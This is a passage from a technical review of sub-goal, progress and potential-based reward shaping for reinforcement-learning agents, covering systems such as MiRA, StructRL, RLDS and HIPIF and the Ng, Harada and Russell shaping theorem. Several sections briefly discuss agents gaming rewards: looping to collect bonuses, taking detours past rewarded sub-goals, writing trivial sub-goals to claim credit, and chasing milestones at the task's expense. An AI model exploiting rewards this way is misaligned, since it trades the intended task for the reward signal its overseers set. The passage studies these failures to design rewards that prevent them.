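After reinforcement learning, MiRA's agent got stuck less often (21%, down from about 33%) but more often stopped with a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong answers partly to the language model that judges outcomes during training, which often checks whether the agent reached the right page but not whether its answer was correct. Milestones that end at the right page wouldn't fix this, because they don't check the answer either.

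### Choosing a list by trial

MiRA uses the first list of sub-goals that the language model writes for each task. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) instead had a language model propose several lists for DoorKey, trained an agent with each, and kept the list that led to the highest average return. That list had three sub-goals: pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal. A list of five, which added walking to the key and walking to the door, led to a lower average return.

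Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's system, SKILL-LR, uses CLIP to identify from an image which sub-goal the agent is working on. CLIP is a network that places images and text in the same embedding space, and the system picks the sub-goal whose text best matches the image. To adapt CLIP to grid worlds, they trained it further on images that a simple rule had labelled from the simulator's state. The rule labels a state "pick up the key" whenever the agent isn't holding the key. This is wrong if the agent has opened the door and then dropped the key, because it no longer needs the key. CLIP correctly chose "go to goal" in this case, even though its training labels came from the rule. A rule that checked the door first would also have chosen the correct sub-goal.

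A language model also writes a reward formula that depends on the current sub-goal, and another network spreads the resulting reward over the steps. In an 8 × 8 DoorKey, over four training runs per method, SKILL-LR learned faster than both PPO with the ordinary reward and a version of itself that ignored the current sub-goal. But some of the alternatives eventually caught up, and a few finished about 5% higher. The speed advantage would also shrink if the comparison counted the training runs needed to choose the list.

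On a longer task with two locked doors, SKILL-LR clearly beat PPO. Most runs of the other methods crashed because of numerical errors, so the comparison with them isn't very informative.

### Assigning every state to a stage

Asking a model about each step of each rollout takes a lot of compute. *STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking a language model at the start for an ordered list of sub-goals and a map that assigns every possible state to a stage from 1 to K. In a maze, for example, the model receives a grid of walls and open cells, and the map assigns cells to stages. A program can then look up the stage of any state in a recording.

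The reward is the change in a score, with the usual discount:

score = −(t / T) × (1 / k)

Here t is the current step, T is the step limit and k is the stage. For example, an agent in stage 1 at step 19 of a possible 100 has a score of −0.19. If it stays in stage 1 at the next step, its score falls to −0.20 and, ignoring the discount, it loses 0.01. If it reaches stage 2 instead, its score rises to −0.10 and it gains 0.09. Delay therefore lowers the score, and progress restores part of what was lost.

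Later stages bring smaller rewards. Around step 50, moving from stage 1 to stage 2 raises the score by about 0.25, while moving from stage 5 to stage 6 raises it by less than 0.02. With a long list of stages, the agent would get little guidance near the end.

Gu and colleagues used these rewards for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and makes no new attempts. On two simple grids, every method they tried found the shortest route, but STO-RL needed fewer training iterations. They also tested two mazes in which the agent pushes a ball to a goal. Each maze had 1,000 recordings, about half of them successful, and the table gives success rates over 100 trials:

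| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, a standard offline algorithm | 24% | 17% |
| IQL with STO-RL's rewards | 68% | 55% |
| Imitation with the same written sub-goals | 21% | 58% |
| HIQL, which learns its own sub-goals | 47% | 38% |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison because they differ only in the reward. In the medium maze, imitation did about as well as STO-RL, although its routes were longer on average.

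STO-RL assumes that every successful trajectory passes through all the sub-goals in order, but the lists written by language models didn't always satisfy this. Gu and colleagues compared lists from four models for the medium maze. Dead ends caused errors in two of the lists, including the one from ChatGPT 5.0, the default model in their experiments. The order was otherwise mostly right, and all four lists led to competitive success rates.

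### Estimating progress from camera images

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng et al., 2026) studies robots in unfamiliar houses, where a language model has no simple grid to divide into stages. The language model is given the instruction and a scene graph, a structured description of the rooms and objects in the house, and writes an ordered list of sub-goals. A vision-language model, Amazon's Nova Pro, then uses the latest two images from the robot's camera to estimate the robot's progress through the list, from 0 to 1.

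VLLR rewards the robot only when the progress estimate reaches a new high. This prevents the robot from being rewarded twice for the same progress, but a single overestimate can block rewards for later progress. Suppose the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 because the model briefly misidentified something as the target. The robot would earn 0.8 for the mistake and nothing more until the estimate passed 0.9.

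VLLR therefore discards any estimate that is too far above the median of its neighbours. Here the median is 0.15, so VLLR discards the 0.9. The robot then earns 0.1 at the first step and another 0.1 at the fourth. The filter only catches brief mistakes, because if the robot kept looking at the wrong object for long enough, most of the neighbouring estimates would be wrong too.

The accuracy of the progress estimates depended heavily on the model. In a recording of a robot searching for a laptop, CLIP's estimates were unrelated to the robot's progress, and a Qwen model marked the laptop as found too early. Nova Pro's estimates rose as the robot saw the laptop and approached it.

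Querying Nova Pro at every step was too slow for a full training run, so VLLR uses it only for the first 200,000 steps, to give PPO's critic a sensible starting point. The remaining 20 to 50 million steps use the outcome reward and a small bonus for confidence, which is higher when the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions. Yong and colleagues tested the two additions separately on tasks in simulated houses:

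| Task | Outcome reward only | With progress estimates | With confidence bonus | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object and pick it up | 65.2% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| Find an object | 85.0% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% |

Each addition helped, but using both was only slightly better than using either one alone. The first column matches the results of FLaRe, an earlier method, so some of the difference may come from other details of training. On the pick-up task, the progress estimates raised the success rate less than the confidence bonus did, but led to shorter routes. Surprisingly, sub-goals helped even though they were used only briefly. The experiment doesn't show whether rewarding them throughout training would work better.

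### Comparing the state with the goal

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, do without an ordered list. Their method, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn a text observation into a set of objects with attributes, such as a potato with a temperature and a location. It describes the goal in the same form and updates both descriptions after every action. The reward depends on how similar they are. For each object in the goal, StateFactory finds the best match among the observed objects:

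match = name similarity × average similarity of the attributes

It then averages the matches over all the objects in the goal. Suppose the task is to put a hot potato on the dining table. With invented similarities for the two attributes, and a name similarity of 1, the scores might be:

| State of the potato | Temperature | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, on the counter | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
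| Cold, in the agent's hand | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Hot, in the agent's hand | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Hot, on the dining table | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the agent has to pick up the potato, but doing so lowers the score because a counter is more like a dining table than a hand is. An ordered list of sub-goals with "pick up the potato" as its first item would avoid this problem.

The similarities come from embeddings, so opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can again look alike. Shen and colleagues measured how often different embedding models rated a paraphrase as closer than a contradiction. The models that did so more often also produced better rewards.

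To measure the quality of the rewards, they collected 2,454 trajectories from five text environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop. Half were expert trajectories, in which the true progress rises evenly to 1, and half were random behaviour with no progress. The error is

error = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true progress. A perfect correlation gives 0, and no correlation gives about 0.71. StateFactory's average error was 0.297, compared with 0.322 when the same language model simply judged progress from the whole history. It did better than the judge in three environments and worse in two. A model trained on all five environments had an error of 0.282, but models trained on only one did much worse in the others.

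This test is probably easier than real training, because random behaviour is easy to tell apart from an expert's. The test includes few near misses like DoorKey's trajectory B.

Shen and colleagues also used the scores to help an agent choose between actions. Its success rate rose from 34.3% to 56.0% in ALFWorld, from 85% to 93% in a block-stacking task, and from 22.6% to 35.0% in simulated science experiments. They didn't train a policy on the scores, so it is unclear whether an agent would learn to exploit errors in the scores.

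### Written or discovered?

Writing a list of sub-goals requires no successful trajectories. This could help in environments like Molinghen and Lenaerts's laser map, where agents rarely succeed but a language model could guess from a description that they need to cross the lasers. However, most of these systems used successes or demonstrations later. MiRA's progress network learned only from successful attempts, STO-RL's recordings included many successes, and VLLR started with a robot that had learned by imitation. Wang and colleagues also point out that an agent that can't reach even the first milestone gets no extra reward and must learn from the outcome alone.

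Written and discovered sub-goals tend to be wrong in different ways. A written list can include steps that the environment doesn't require, such as visiting a dead end or a particular web page. MiRA's recall of 0.60 suggests that this is common, although the checker probably missed some milestones that the agent had reached. A discovered sub-goal that every recorded success shares has a recall of 1 on those recordings by definition, but it may only be a habit of the agent that made them.

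There is little direct evidence about which kind works better. STO-RL beat HIQL, which learns its own sub-goals, but the two also use different training algorithms. The app milestones that slightly outperformed *ProgRM*'s recipes came from the benchmark, not a language model.

A method could also use trajectories to correct a written list. If many successful agents reach a user's posts through the profile page, the method could drop the milestone about visiting the discussion board, or accept either route. MiRA measures how well its milestones agree with success overall, but it doesn't revise the list for a particular task. SKILL-LR chooses between lists, but it needs a training run for each one. Counting how often successful agents skip a milestone would need only the recorded trajectories.

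## Turning completed sub-goals into rewards

Once a program or a model can detect that an agent has completed a sub-goal, the designer must decide how to reward it. Every sub-goal can earn the same amount, or the amount can depend on the sub-goal's importance or how quickly the agent completes it. The agent can receive the reward at the step where it completes the sub-goal, or the reward can count towards a single score for the whole rollout. Sub-goal rewards can be added to the outcome reward or make up a share of it. The designer also needs rules for when an agent repeats a sub-goal or completes sub-goals in the wrong order.

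### Adding a bonus

St-Arnaud and colleagues' dense version of DoorKey is a simple example. It gives bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door, on top of the 1 for reaching the goal. This scheme needs no rules about order or repetition because the agent can't unlock the door without the key, can't lock it again, and has no action for dropping the key.

Few tasks are so convenient, and in most of them the sub-goals also differ more in importance. Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, trained language models to answer questions that take several rounds of searching. The sub-goals are intermediate facts, such as the name of a person whom the question only describes. Each sub-goal has a weight, and the weights for a question add up to 1. The reward for a rollout is

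reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × (total weight of the sub-goals solved)

Suppose a question has three sub-goals with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that solves the first two but gives the wrong answer earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Wrong answers earn at most 0.3, while correct answers earn at least 1.

InfoFlow uses GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this reduces the effect of the 0.3 factor. If every rollout in a group gives a wrong answer, the advantages are the same whether the factor is 0.3 or 0.03. The agent can now learn from a group of failures, but the same scaling applies when every answer is correct. A good rollout that found the answer without solving one of the listed sub-goals could then get a strongly negative advantage.

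Luo and colleagues removed each part of their system in turn. The scores are percentages for the 7B model:

| Version | Seven general question sets (average) | BrowseComp-Plus (hard searches) | Questions like those in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 46.2 | 23.2 | 47.8 |
| Without sub-goal rewards | 44.9 | 21.4 | 44.5 |
| Without search hints | 45.8 | 20.1 | 42.1 |
| Without initial training on successful examples | 38.4 | 10.2 | 32.5 |

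The sub-goal rewards helped slightly on all three sets, by about 15 questions out of 830 on BrowseComp-Plus. The hints, which are search queries that the system inserts when an agent hasn't answered by the fifth turn, helped more on the two harder sets. The effect of the sub-goal rewards may be small because InfoFlow adds all the rewards together before training. Like *StateForge*'s score, the total shows that a rollout made progress but not which searches produced it.

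### Order, repetition and pace

StructRL, the robot-training system by Yin and colleagues, rewards each sub-goal when the robot completes it. Most of the experiments use RoboCasa365, in which a robot arm on a moving base does chores in simulated kitchens. For each of 16 tasks, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 receives only the command and returns a list of sub-goals in stages. The robot can complete the sub-goals within a stage in any order, but it has to finish one stage before the next one counts. When the task is to put some chicken and a vegetable in a bowl and the bowl in the fridge, the stages are:

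1. Chicken in the bowl; vegetable in the bowl.
2. Bowl in the fridge.

A program then uses fixed templates to turn each phrase into a test of the simulator's state. For example, "place the chicken in the bowl" becomes a test of whether the chicken is inside or resting on the bowl. The program drops a sub-goal if it fits no template, duplicates another or is already true at the start. It also replays 100 human demonstrations of each task and drops any sub-goal that occurs too rarely to estimate when it happens. This leaves 38 sub-goals, or about 2.4 per task.

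During training, StructRL rewards each sub-goal only once, and only if the robot has completed every earlier stage. This prevents an agent from collecting the reward for a late step without doing the earlier ones, a problem that *HIRL* pointed out. But the stages are less flexible than the automaton that Baert and colleagues learned from demonstrations. Their task of building two stacks of two blocks has six valid orders. With both bottom blocks in the first stage and both top blocks in the second, StructRL would allow only four of them. A robot that finished one stack before starting the other would place its first top block too early to earn the reward.

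The size of the reward depends on the robot's pace:

reward = 0.6 / (1 + T / T_d)

T is the time since the robot's last rewarded sub-goal, and T_d is the average time that the sub-goal took in the demonstrations once its prerequisites were complete. A robot that takes exactly as long as the demonstrators earns 0.6 / 2 = 0.3:

| Robot's time compared with demonstrations | Reward |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.40 |
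| Equal | 0.30 |
| Double | 0.20 |
| Five times | 0.10 |

Finishing the whole task adds a reward of 2, so at this rate the sub-goals in an average task are worth about a third as much as finishing it.

T_d and T start from different points when a stage has several sub-goals. Suppose the demonstrators put the chicken in the bowl after 10 units of time and the vegetable in after 20. Neither sub-goal has a prerequisite, so T_d is 10 for the chicken and 20 for the vegetable. A robot that keeps the same pace earns 0.3 for the chicken. For the vegetable, T counts only the 10 units since the chicken, so the robot earns 0.4. The formula therefore gives a larger reward to whichever sub-goal usually comes later in a stage, although nothing suggests that it matters more.

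### What StructRL's rewards achieved

Yin and colleagues tested these rewards on the robot-control models GR00T-N1.5 and π0.5, with the following success rates on RoboCasa365:

| Training | GR00T-N1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 38.6% | 39.3% |
| PPO, outcome reward | 40.2% | 41.1% |
| GRPO, outcome reward (SimpleVLA-RL) | 41.5% | 41.9% |
| GRPO, StructRL's rewards | 44.9% | 43.2% |
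| PPO, StructRL's rewards | 49.1% | 45.8% |

On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten tabletop tasks, PPO with StructRL's rewards raised both GR00T-N1.5 and π0.5 from 90.6% to over 96%. SimpleVLA-RL reached 92.4% with GR00T-N1.5 and 94.0% with π0.5.

The table also suggests that the timing of a reward matters. GRPO did slightly better than PPO with only an outcome reward, but PPO did clearly better with StructRL's rewards. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because PPO connects each reward to the actions that earned it, whereas their version of GRPO first adds up all the rewards in a rollout. SimpleVLA-RL differs from the other methods in more than its use of GRPO, so those differences may also affect the comparison, but the pattern is the same for both models.

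To find out which rules mattered, Yin and colleagues added them to PPO one at a time, using GR00T-N1.5:

| Reward | RoboCasa365 | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Plus 0.3 for each sub-goal | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| Plus pacing | 47.9% | 95.9% |
| Plus the rule about order | 49.2% | 96.4% |

Most of the gain came from giving a fixed reward for each sub-goal. The other two rules added between 0.5 and 1.3 points each. Repeated evaluations of the full system on RoboCasa365 varied by about 1.1 points, so these smaller gains could be noise. The rule about order could also help on at most 10 of the 16 kitchen tasks, because the other six have only one stage.

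Pacing can lower success rates if the reference times are poor. When Yin and colleagues replaced the demonstrators' times with an equal share of the step limit for each sub-goal, success on RoboCasa365 fell from 49.2% to 43.1%, below the 47.4% for fixed rewards without pacing. Step limits are usually generous, so the robot may have earned close to the maximum reward for every sub-goal even when it was slow.

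The quality of the sub-goal list mattered too. Success was 45.7% with sub-goals from a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-9B. The trained policy improved little on 16 long kitchen tasks not used in training, succeeding 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% before reinforcement learning.

Yin and colleagues also compared StructRL's rewards with those from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from each camera frame. Its developers trained it on a million trajectories, including some from LIBERO-Long. Both versions used PPO, the same outcome reward, and intermediate rewards of matched overall size. On LIBERO-Long, StructRL's rewards gave success rates of 96.6% with GR00T-N1.5 and 96.2% with π0.5, compared with 94.2% and 93.0% for Robometer's.

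StructRL had a large advantage in this test because it could read the exact position of every object from the simulator. On a real robot, a program would have to infer most of these facts from cameras, as Robometer does. The result is good evidence for using exact checks where they exist, but it doesn't show that a list of sub-goals would beat a progress estimate if both had to rely on images.

### Dividing the outcome reward

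Dividing the outcome reward avoids the risk that bonuses outweigh the reward for completing the task. HISR divides the outcome reward among segments of a trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLDS, a method for language-model agents that divides the reward among skills.

They give the example of two rollouts that both score 0.4 in ScienceWorld, a text environment where agents carry out simple science experiments. In one, the agent fails to collect all the items it needs. In the other, it collects them but misinterprets the results. GRPO gives both rollouts the same advantage, so it can't reward the second agent for collecting the items while correcting its reasoning.

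In RLDS, the agent's own language model grades each rollout from 1 to 5 on every skill in a fixed list. Each skill then gets a share of the rollout's reward, R:

share of skill k = R × (grade of skill k − 1) / (sum of all grades − number of skills)

Subtracting 1 from each grade gives a skill with the lowest grade no reward. If all the grades are 1, the skills share the reward equally. The shares always add up to R, so the model can't raise its own reward by grading generously.

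With invented grades for two skills, the example works like this:

| | Collecting items | Interpreting results |
|---|---|---|
| Grades, first rollout | 2 | 4 |
| Grades, second rollout | 4 | 2 |
| Shares, first rollout | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shares, second rollout | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average share | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantages, first rollout | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Advantages, second rollout | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The model also identifies the turn that decided how well each skill went. RLDS uses a bell-shaped curve to concentrate that skill's advantage around that turn. In the second rollout, training therefore encourages what the agent did around when it collected the items and discourages what it did when it read the results.

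Much of the effect comes from the choice of turns. If all the skills have equal weight, a rollout's advantages add up to the same total as in GRPO, apart from a constant factor. In this example, both totals are zero. Without the choice of turns, the division would matter only if some skills had more weight than others.

One drawback of fixing the total is that a skill's share depends on the grades of the other skills, so improving one can lower the credit for another. Suppose two rollouts both score 1 and both get a 5 for collecting items, but the first gets a 5 for interpreting results and the second gets a 1. Their shares for collecting are 0.5 and 1, respectively. The rollout that did both well gets a negative advantage for collecting, despite its perfect grade.

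Dividing the reward also doesn't help when the reward is zero. DoorKey failures B and C both score 0, so every share is 0, regardless of the grades the agent gets for fetching the key.

Terzolo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four benchmarks. Besides ScienceWorld, these were FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes; HotpotQA, where it answers questions that need several facts from Wikipedia; and DeepResearch, where it writes long answers with citations. The gains in the table are relative to GRPO's score:

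| Benchmark | Turn limit | Gain over GRPO | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | +1.9% ± 5.1% | +126% |
| DeepResearch | 10 | +0.7% ± 1.7% | +64% |
| FrozenLake | 10 | +11.7% ± 3.8% | +139% |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | +26.7% ± 4.8% | −11% |

The score rose by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 on FrozenLake. The gains on the other two are within the margin of error.

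These results probably overstate the effect of dividing the reward. RLDS also has the agent reflect on its worst failures and retry them, then trains it to imitate the successful retries, and the headline gains are for this whole package over plain GRPO. FrozenLake rewards only the final outcome, so failed rollouts have no reward to divide, which makes it more likely that the retries contributed to the gain there. A training step on FrozenLake also took 2.4 times as long with RLDS, and Terzolo and colleagues didn't give GRPO the same total time. The margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

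Terzolo and colleagues needed several attempts to write the list of skills for each environment. They recommend skills that correspond to stages of the task, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. When the skills were more abstract, such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to assign them all to the same turn. RLDS therefore seems to work best when its skills resemble ordinary sub-goals.

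### Penalising wasted steps

Some methods penalise steps that clearly achieve nothing instead of rewarding progress. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language-model agent that writes its own sub-goals as it works. When the agent decides it has finished a sub-goal, the system replaces the detailed history of that sub-goal with a short record, and the agent writes the next one.

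A bonus for completing these sub-goals would be easy to exploit, since the agent could write trivial ones and declare them finished. HIPIF instead subtracts from the score of a step if:

- the sub-goal mentions an object that isn't there;
- a sub-goal in a successful rollout ends with a failed action;
- the agent repeats an action within a sub-goal and gets the same response;
- the output has the wrong format.

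The second rule applies only to successful rollouts because the outcome reward would otherwise reinforce any bad sub-goal they contain. The third applies only within a sub-goal, so the agent can return to the same cupboard later for a different object without a penalty.

Each step's score is the outcome reward minus any penalties at that step. HIPIF then compares the scores of all the steps in a group of rollouts. With a 3B model, it succeeded on 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, 63.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 64.8% of ScienceWorld tasks. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state, scored 93.8%, 60.9% and 58.1%. Without the penalties, HIPIF fell to 90.3%, 57.9% and 57.0%, below GiGPO on all three. Removing the sub-goals and summaries lowered ALFWorld success more, to 73.9%, so much of HIPIF's benefit comes from how the agent organises its work.

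*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a single penalty and no sub-goals. The agent loses 1/40 of the success reward whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one from the same attempt. Forty repeats therefore cancel the reward for a success, and an ALFWorld attempt can last 50 steps.

On DoorKey, this penalty would separate the trajectories differently from a bonus. If the agent can see the whole grid, trajectory A contains no repeats, B contains 91, all from bumping into the wall, and C contains 97 from spinning. The totals for B and C are nearly the same, so they barely reflect that B got through the door. But none of B's penalties fall on fetching the key or opening the door, which would be quite informative with PPO because it can use the timing.

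Dupty and colleagues tested the penalty by training two 1.5B models with PPO for 100 steps, with identical settings except for the penalty. They then ran both on the same 128 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Attempts in which the agent sees the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per attempt | 10.1 | 5.1 |

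The agent with the penalty also succeeded considerably more often. After 300 training steps, a model with the penalty completed 94.5% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 82.8% for a GiGPO model that Dupty and colleagues trained themselves. The models in this second comparison also used different algorithms, so the first comparison is better evidence of the penalty's effect.

The penalty works without successful rollouts, and nobody has to write or discover sub-goals. Like GiGPO, it depends on exact matches between observations. It can also penalise useful steps, because an agent that returns to a counter for a second object may see exactly the same description as before. Each penalty is 1/40 of the success reward, so a few such mistakes would do little harm.

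### When denser rewards help

Denser rewards should help most in long tasks, where an outcome reward has to explain the most actions. StructRL's results support this for one of its two models. The table shows how many percentage points StructRL added to PPO with an outcome reward, averaged over three evaluation runs:

| Task length (steps) | GR00T-N1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1,000 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
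| 1,000–1,400 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| 1,400–2,900 | 8.7 | 2.8 |

The gain grows with task length for GR00T-N1.5 but shrinks for π0.5. The shortest group contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could distort its result. On three easier LIBERO suites, StructRL beat SimpleVLA-RL by less than one point, but success rates there were already above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

The variety of skills in a task may matter as well as its length. FrozenLake and DeepResearch both allow ten turns, but RLDS helped only on FrozenLake. Terzolo and colleagues measured how often a rollout was above average on one skill and below average on another. This happened persistently on ScienceWorld, where the decisive turns also ranged from about turn 2 to turn 13. On HotpotQA and DeepResearch, the skills tended to rise and fall together, so separate scores added little information beyond the total.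 A designer could check whether the skills vary separately in a sample of rollouts before adding the extra grading.

The effect of model size is less clear. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, report a finding that smaller models benefit from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learn faster with simpler dense rewards. This concerns which kind of dense reward to use, and doesn't imply that larger models can do without one. Diao and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they removed HIPIF's penalties from models of two sizes. The success rates fell by this many points:

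| Benchmark | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| VirtualHome | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 7.8 | 2.3 |

The penalties helped the larger model less than the smaller one on ScienceWorld, but slightly more on the other two. Both models are small by current standards. Dupty and colleagues, who trained only a 1.5B model, expect that larger models may repeat themselves less, so a repetition penalty would have less to correct.

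## When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a reward for a sub-goal can change which policy is best. An agent may earn more by collecting the same bonus repeatedly than by finishing the task, or it may take a longer route because that route passes a sub-goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of reward that avoids both problems.

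### The theorem and its proof

The method starts with a potential function, Φ, which gives each state a score. A designer might give higher scores to states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem says that adding F to the ordinary reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer chose.

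To see why, take an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to a final state s_N. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. The sum telescopes, meaning that everything in the middle cancels and only the two ends remain:

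γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, this is −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't affect the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The argument also works from any later state s, where the expected return of every action falls by Φ(s). Klassen (2016) adds in lecture slides on the theorem that this holds for every policy, not only the best ones, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

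The final potential has to be zero because γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on how and when the attempt ends, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) examines this condition. Suppose γ is 0.9, holding a key has a potential of 1/3, and this potential still counts at the end. An agent that picks up the key and ends the attempt on step 2, perhaps by walking into a trap, gets a return of 0.9²/3 = 0.27. An agent that carries the key to the goal on step 20 gets only about 0.18, including the discounted goal reward of 1. With a final potential of zero, the agent gets 0 for ending in the trap and about 0.14 for reaching the goal.

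Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, could make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't be sure that any other change will preserve the best policy.

### A loop and a detour

Suppose DoorKey let the agent drop the key. Let Φ be 1/3 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.9. The table compares the correct reward with one that leaves out the discount factor:

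| Action | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Φ(s') − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| Put it down | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Total, discounting the second step | 0 | 0.033 |

With the correct added reward, the agent gains nothing by picking up the key and putting it down again. If the added reward omits the discount factor, the agent gains a net 0.033 from each loop, because the penalty for putting the key down comes one step after the reward for picking it up and is therefore discounted more.

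Leaving out γ adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s') to the reward at every step. Here that is 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033 for each step that ends with the agent holding the key, so an agent that kept the key would do even better than one that looped. The correct reward removes this incentive by subtracting 0.033 for each further step that the agent holds the key, which gradually cancels the 0.3 reward for picking it up.

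Rewarding each sub-goal only once, as StructRL does, also prevents loops, but it doesn't prevent detours. Suppose there are two routes to a goal worth 1. The direct one takes 5 steps, and the other takes 9 steps and passes a sub-goal on step 3. With γ at 0.9, the goal is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 by the direct route and 0.9⁸ = 0.430 by the detour. A bonus of 0.3 for the sub-goal adds 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243 to the detour:

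| Reward | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Goal and once-only bonus of 0.3 | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Goal and potential of 1/3 after the sub-goal | 0.656 | 0.430 |

The bonus makes the detour the best policy. A bonus of 0.27 would have left the best policy unchanged and one of 0.28 would not, but a designer would need to know the lengths of both routes to find that threshold. The potential in the last row also gives 0.3 at the sub-goal, but the agent then loses 0.033 on each of the next five steps and 0.333 on reaching the goal. After discounting, these losses cancel the 0.3, so the detour gains nothing.

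### Potentials with a memory

In the original theorem, the potential depends only on the current state. This isn't enough for the detour, because once the agent has moved on, its position doesn't show whether it visited the sub-goal. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the potential depend on h, the history of states so far:

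Φ(h) = η × (number of sub-goals completed in order)

η sets the size of each increase. The proof barely changes, because each potential still appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the history at any point in an attempt doesn't depend on the agent's next action. Okudo and Yamada assume in their proof that the attempt never ends, so discounting shrinks the last potential to zero. If an attempt does end, the potential must also drop to zero at the end.

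Sub-goal methods may need potentials that change during training too, for example when a method discovers a new sub-goal or a progress model improves. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee to this case in 2012. The reward becomes

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s)

where each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in that state. Suppose an agent picks up the key when its potential is 1/3, and the potential rises to 1/2 while the agent holds it for one more step. The agent earns 0.3 for picking up the key, 0.9 × 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.117 for the next step, and −0.5 for putting it down. After discounting, the total is 0.3 + 0.105 − 0.405 = 0. If the program subtracted the new potential of 1/2 on the second step instead of the old 1/3, the agent would end up with a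 loss of 0.15.

### Why MiRA falls outside the theorem

MiRA, the web agent that learns from four milestones per task, receives an added reward of α times the change in its predicted progress. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't cover this reward. The first is that it omits the discount factor γ. With their γ of 0.9 and best α of 0.3, the omission is equivalent to an extra reward of 0.03 times the predicted progress at every step.

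The second reason is that MiRA's critic learns only from the final outcome. In ordinary training with potential-based rewards, the critic also learns to predict those rewards, which lowers its predictions by Φ(s). Part of the policy's training signal is the return minus the critic's prediction, and in MiRA only the return includes progress rewards. Progress can therefore raise an action's score even in an attempt that fails. The formula also has no reset to zero at the end, so a failed attempt appears to keep its progress rewards.

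These departures may be partly why the milestones help, but they make the size of α important. Wang and colleagues measured success on a validation set with different values:

| α | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 30.9–31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 28.5% falling to 25.5% |

They attribute the fall at high values to agents learning to make progress on milestones at the expense of the task. This is plausible, but the numbers don't prove that the best policy changed, because even a reward that satisfies the theorem can interfere with training if it is too large.

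### The best policy and the one training finds

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may never find. Okudo and Yamada's experiments show how large the gap can be. They asked people for sub-goals in three tasks: crossing a grid of four rooms, steering a ball around obstacles, and picking up an object with a simulated robot arm. They then compared their history-based potential with random sub-goals and with a simpler potential that is positive only while the agent is on a sub-goal:

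| Measure | No shaping | People's sub-goals | Random sub-goals | Simpler potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes until the agent needs under 50 steps | 53.9 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 376 |
| Ball: episodes until the agent needs under 1,000 steps | 101 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 92 |
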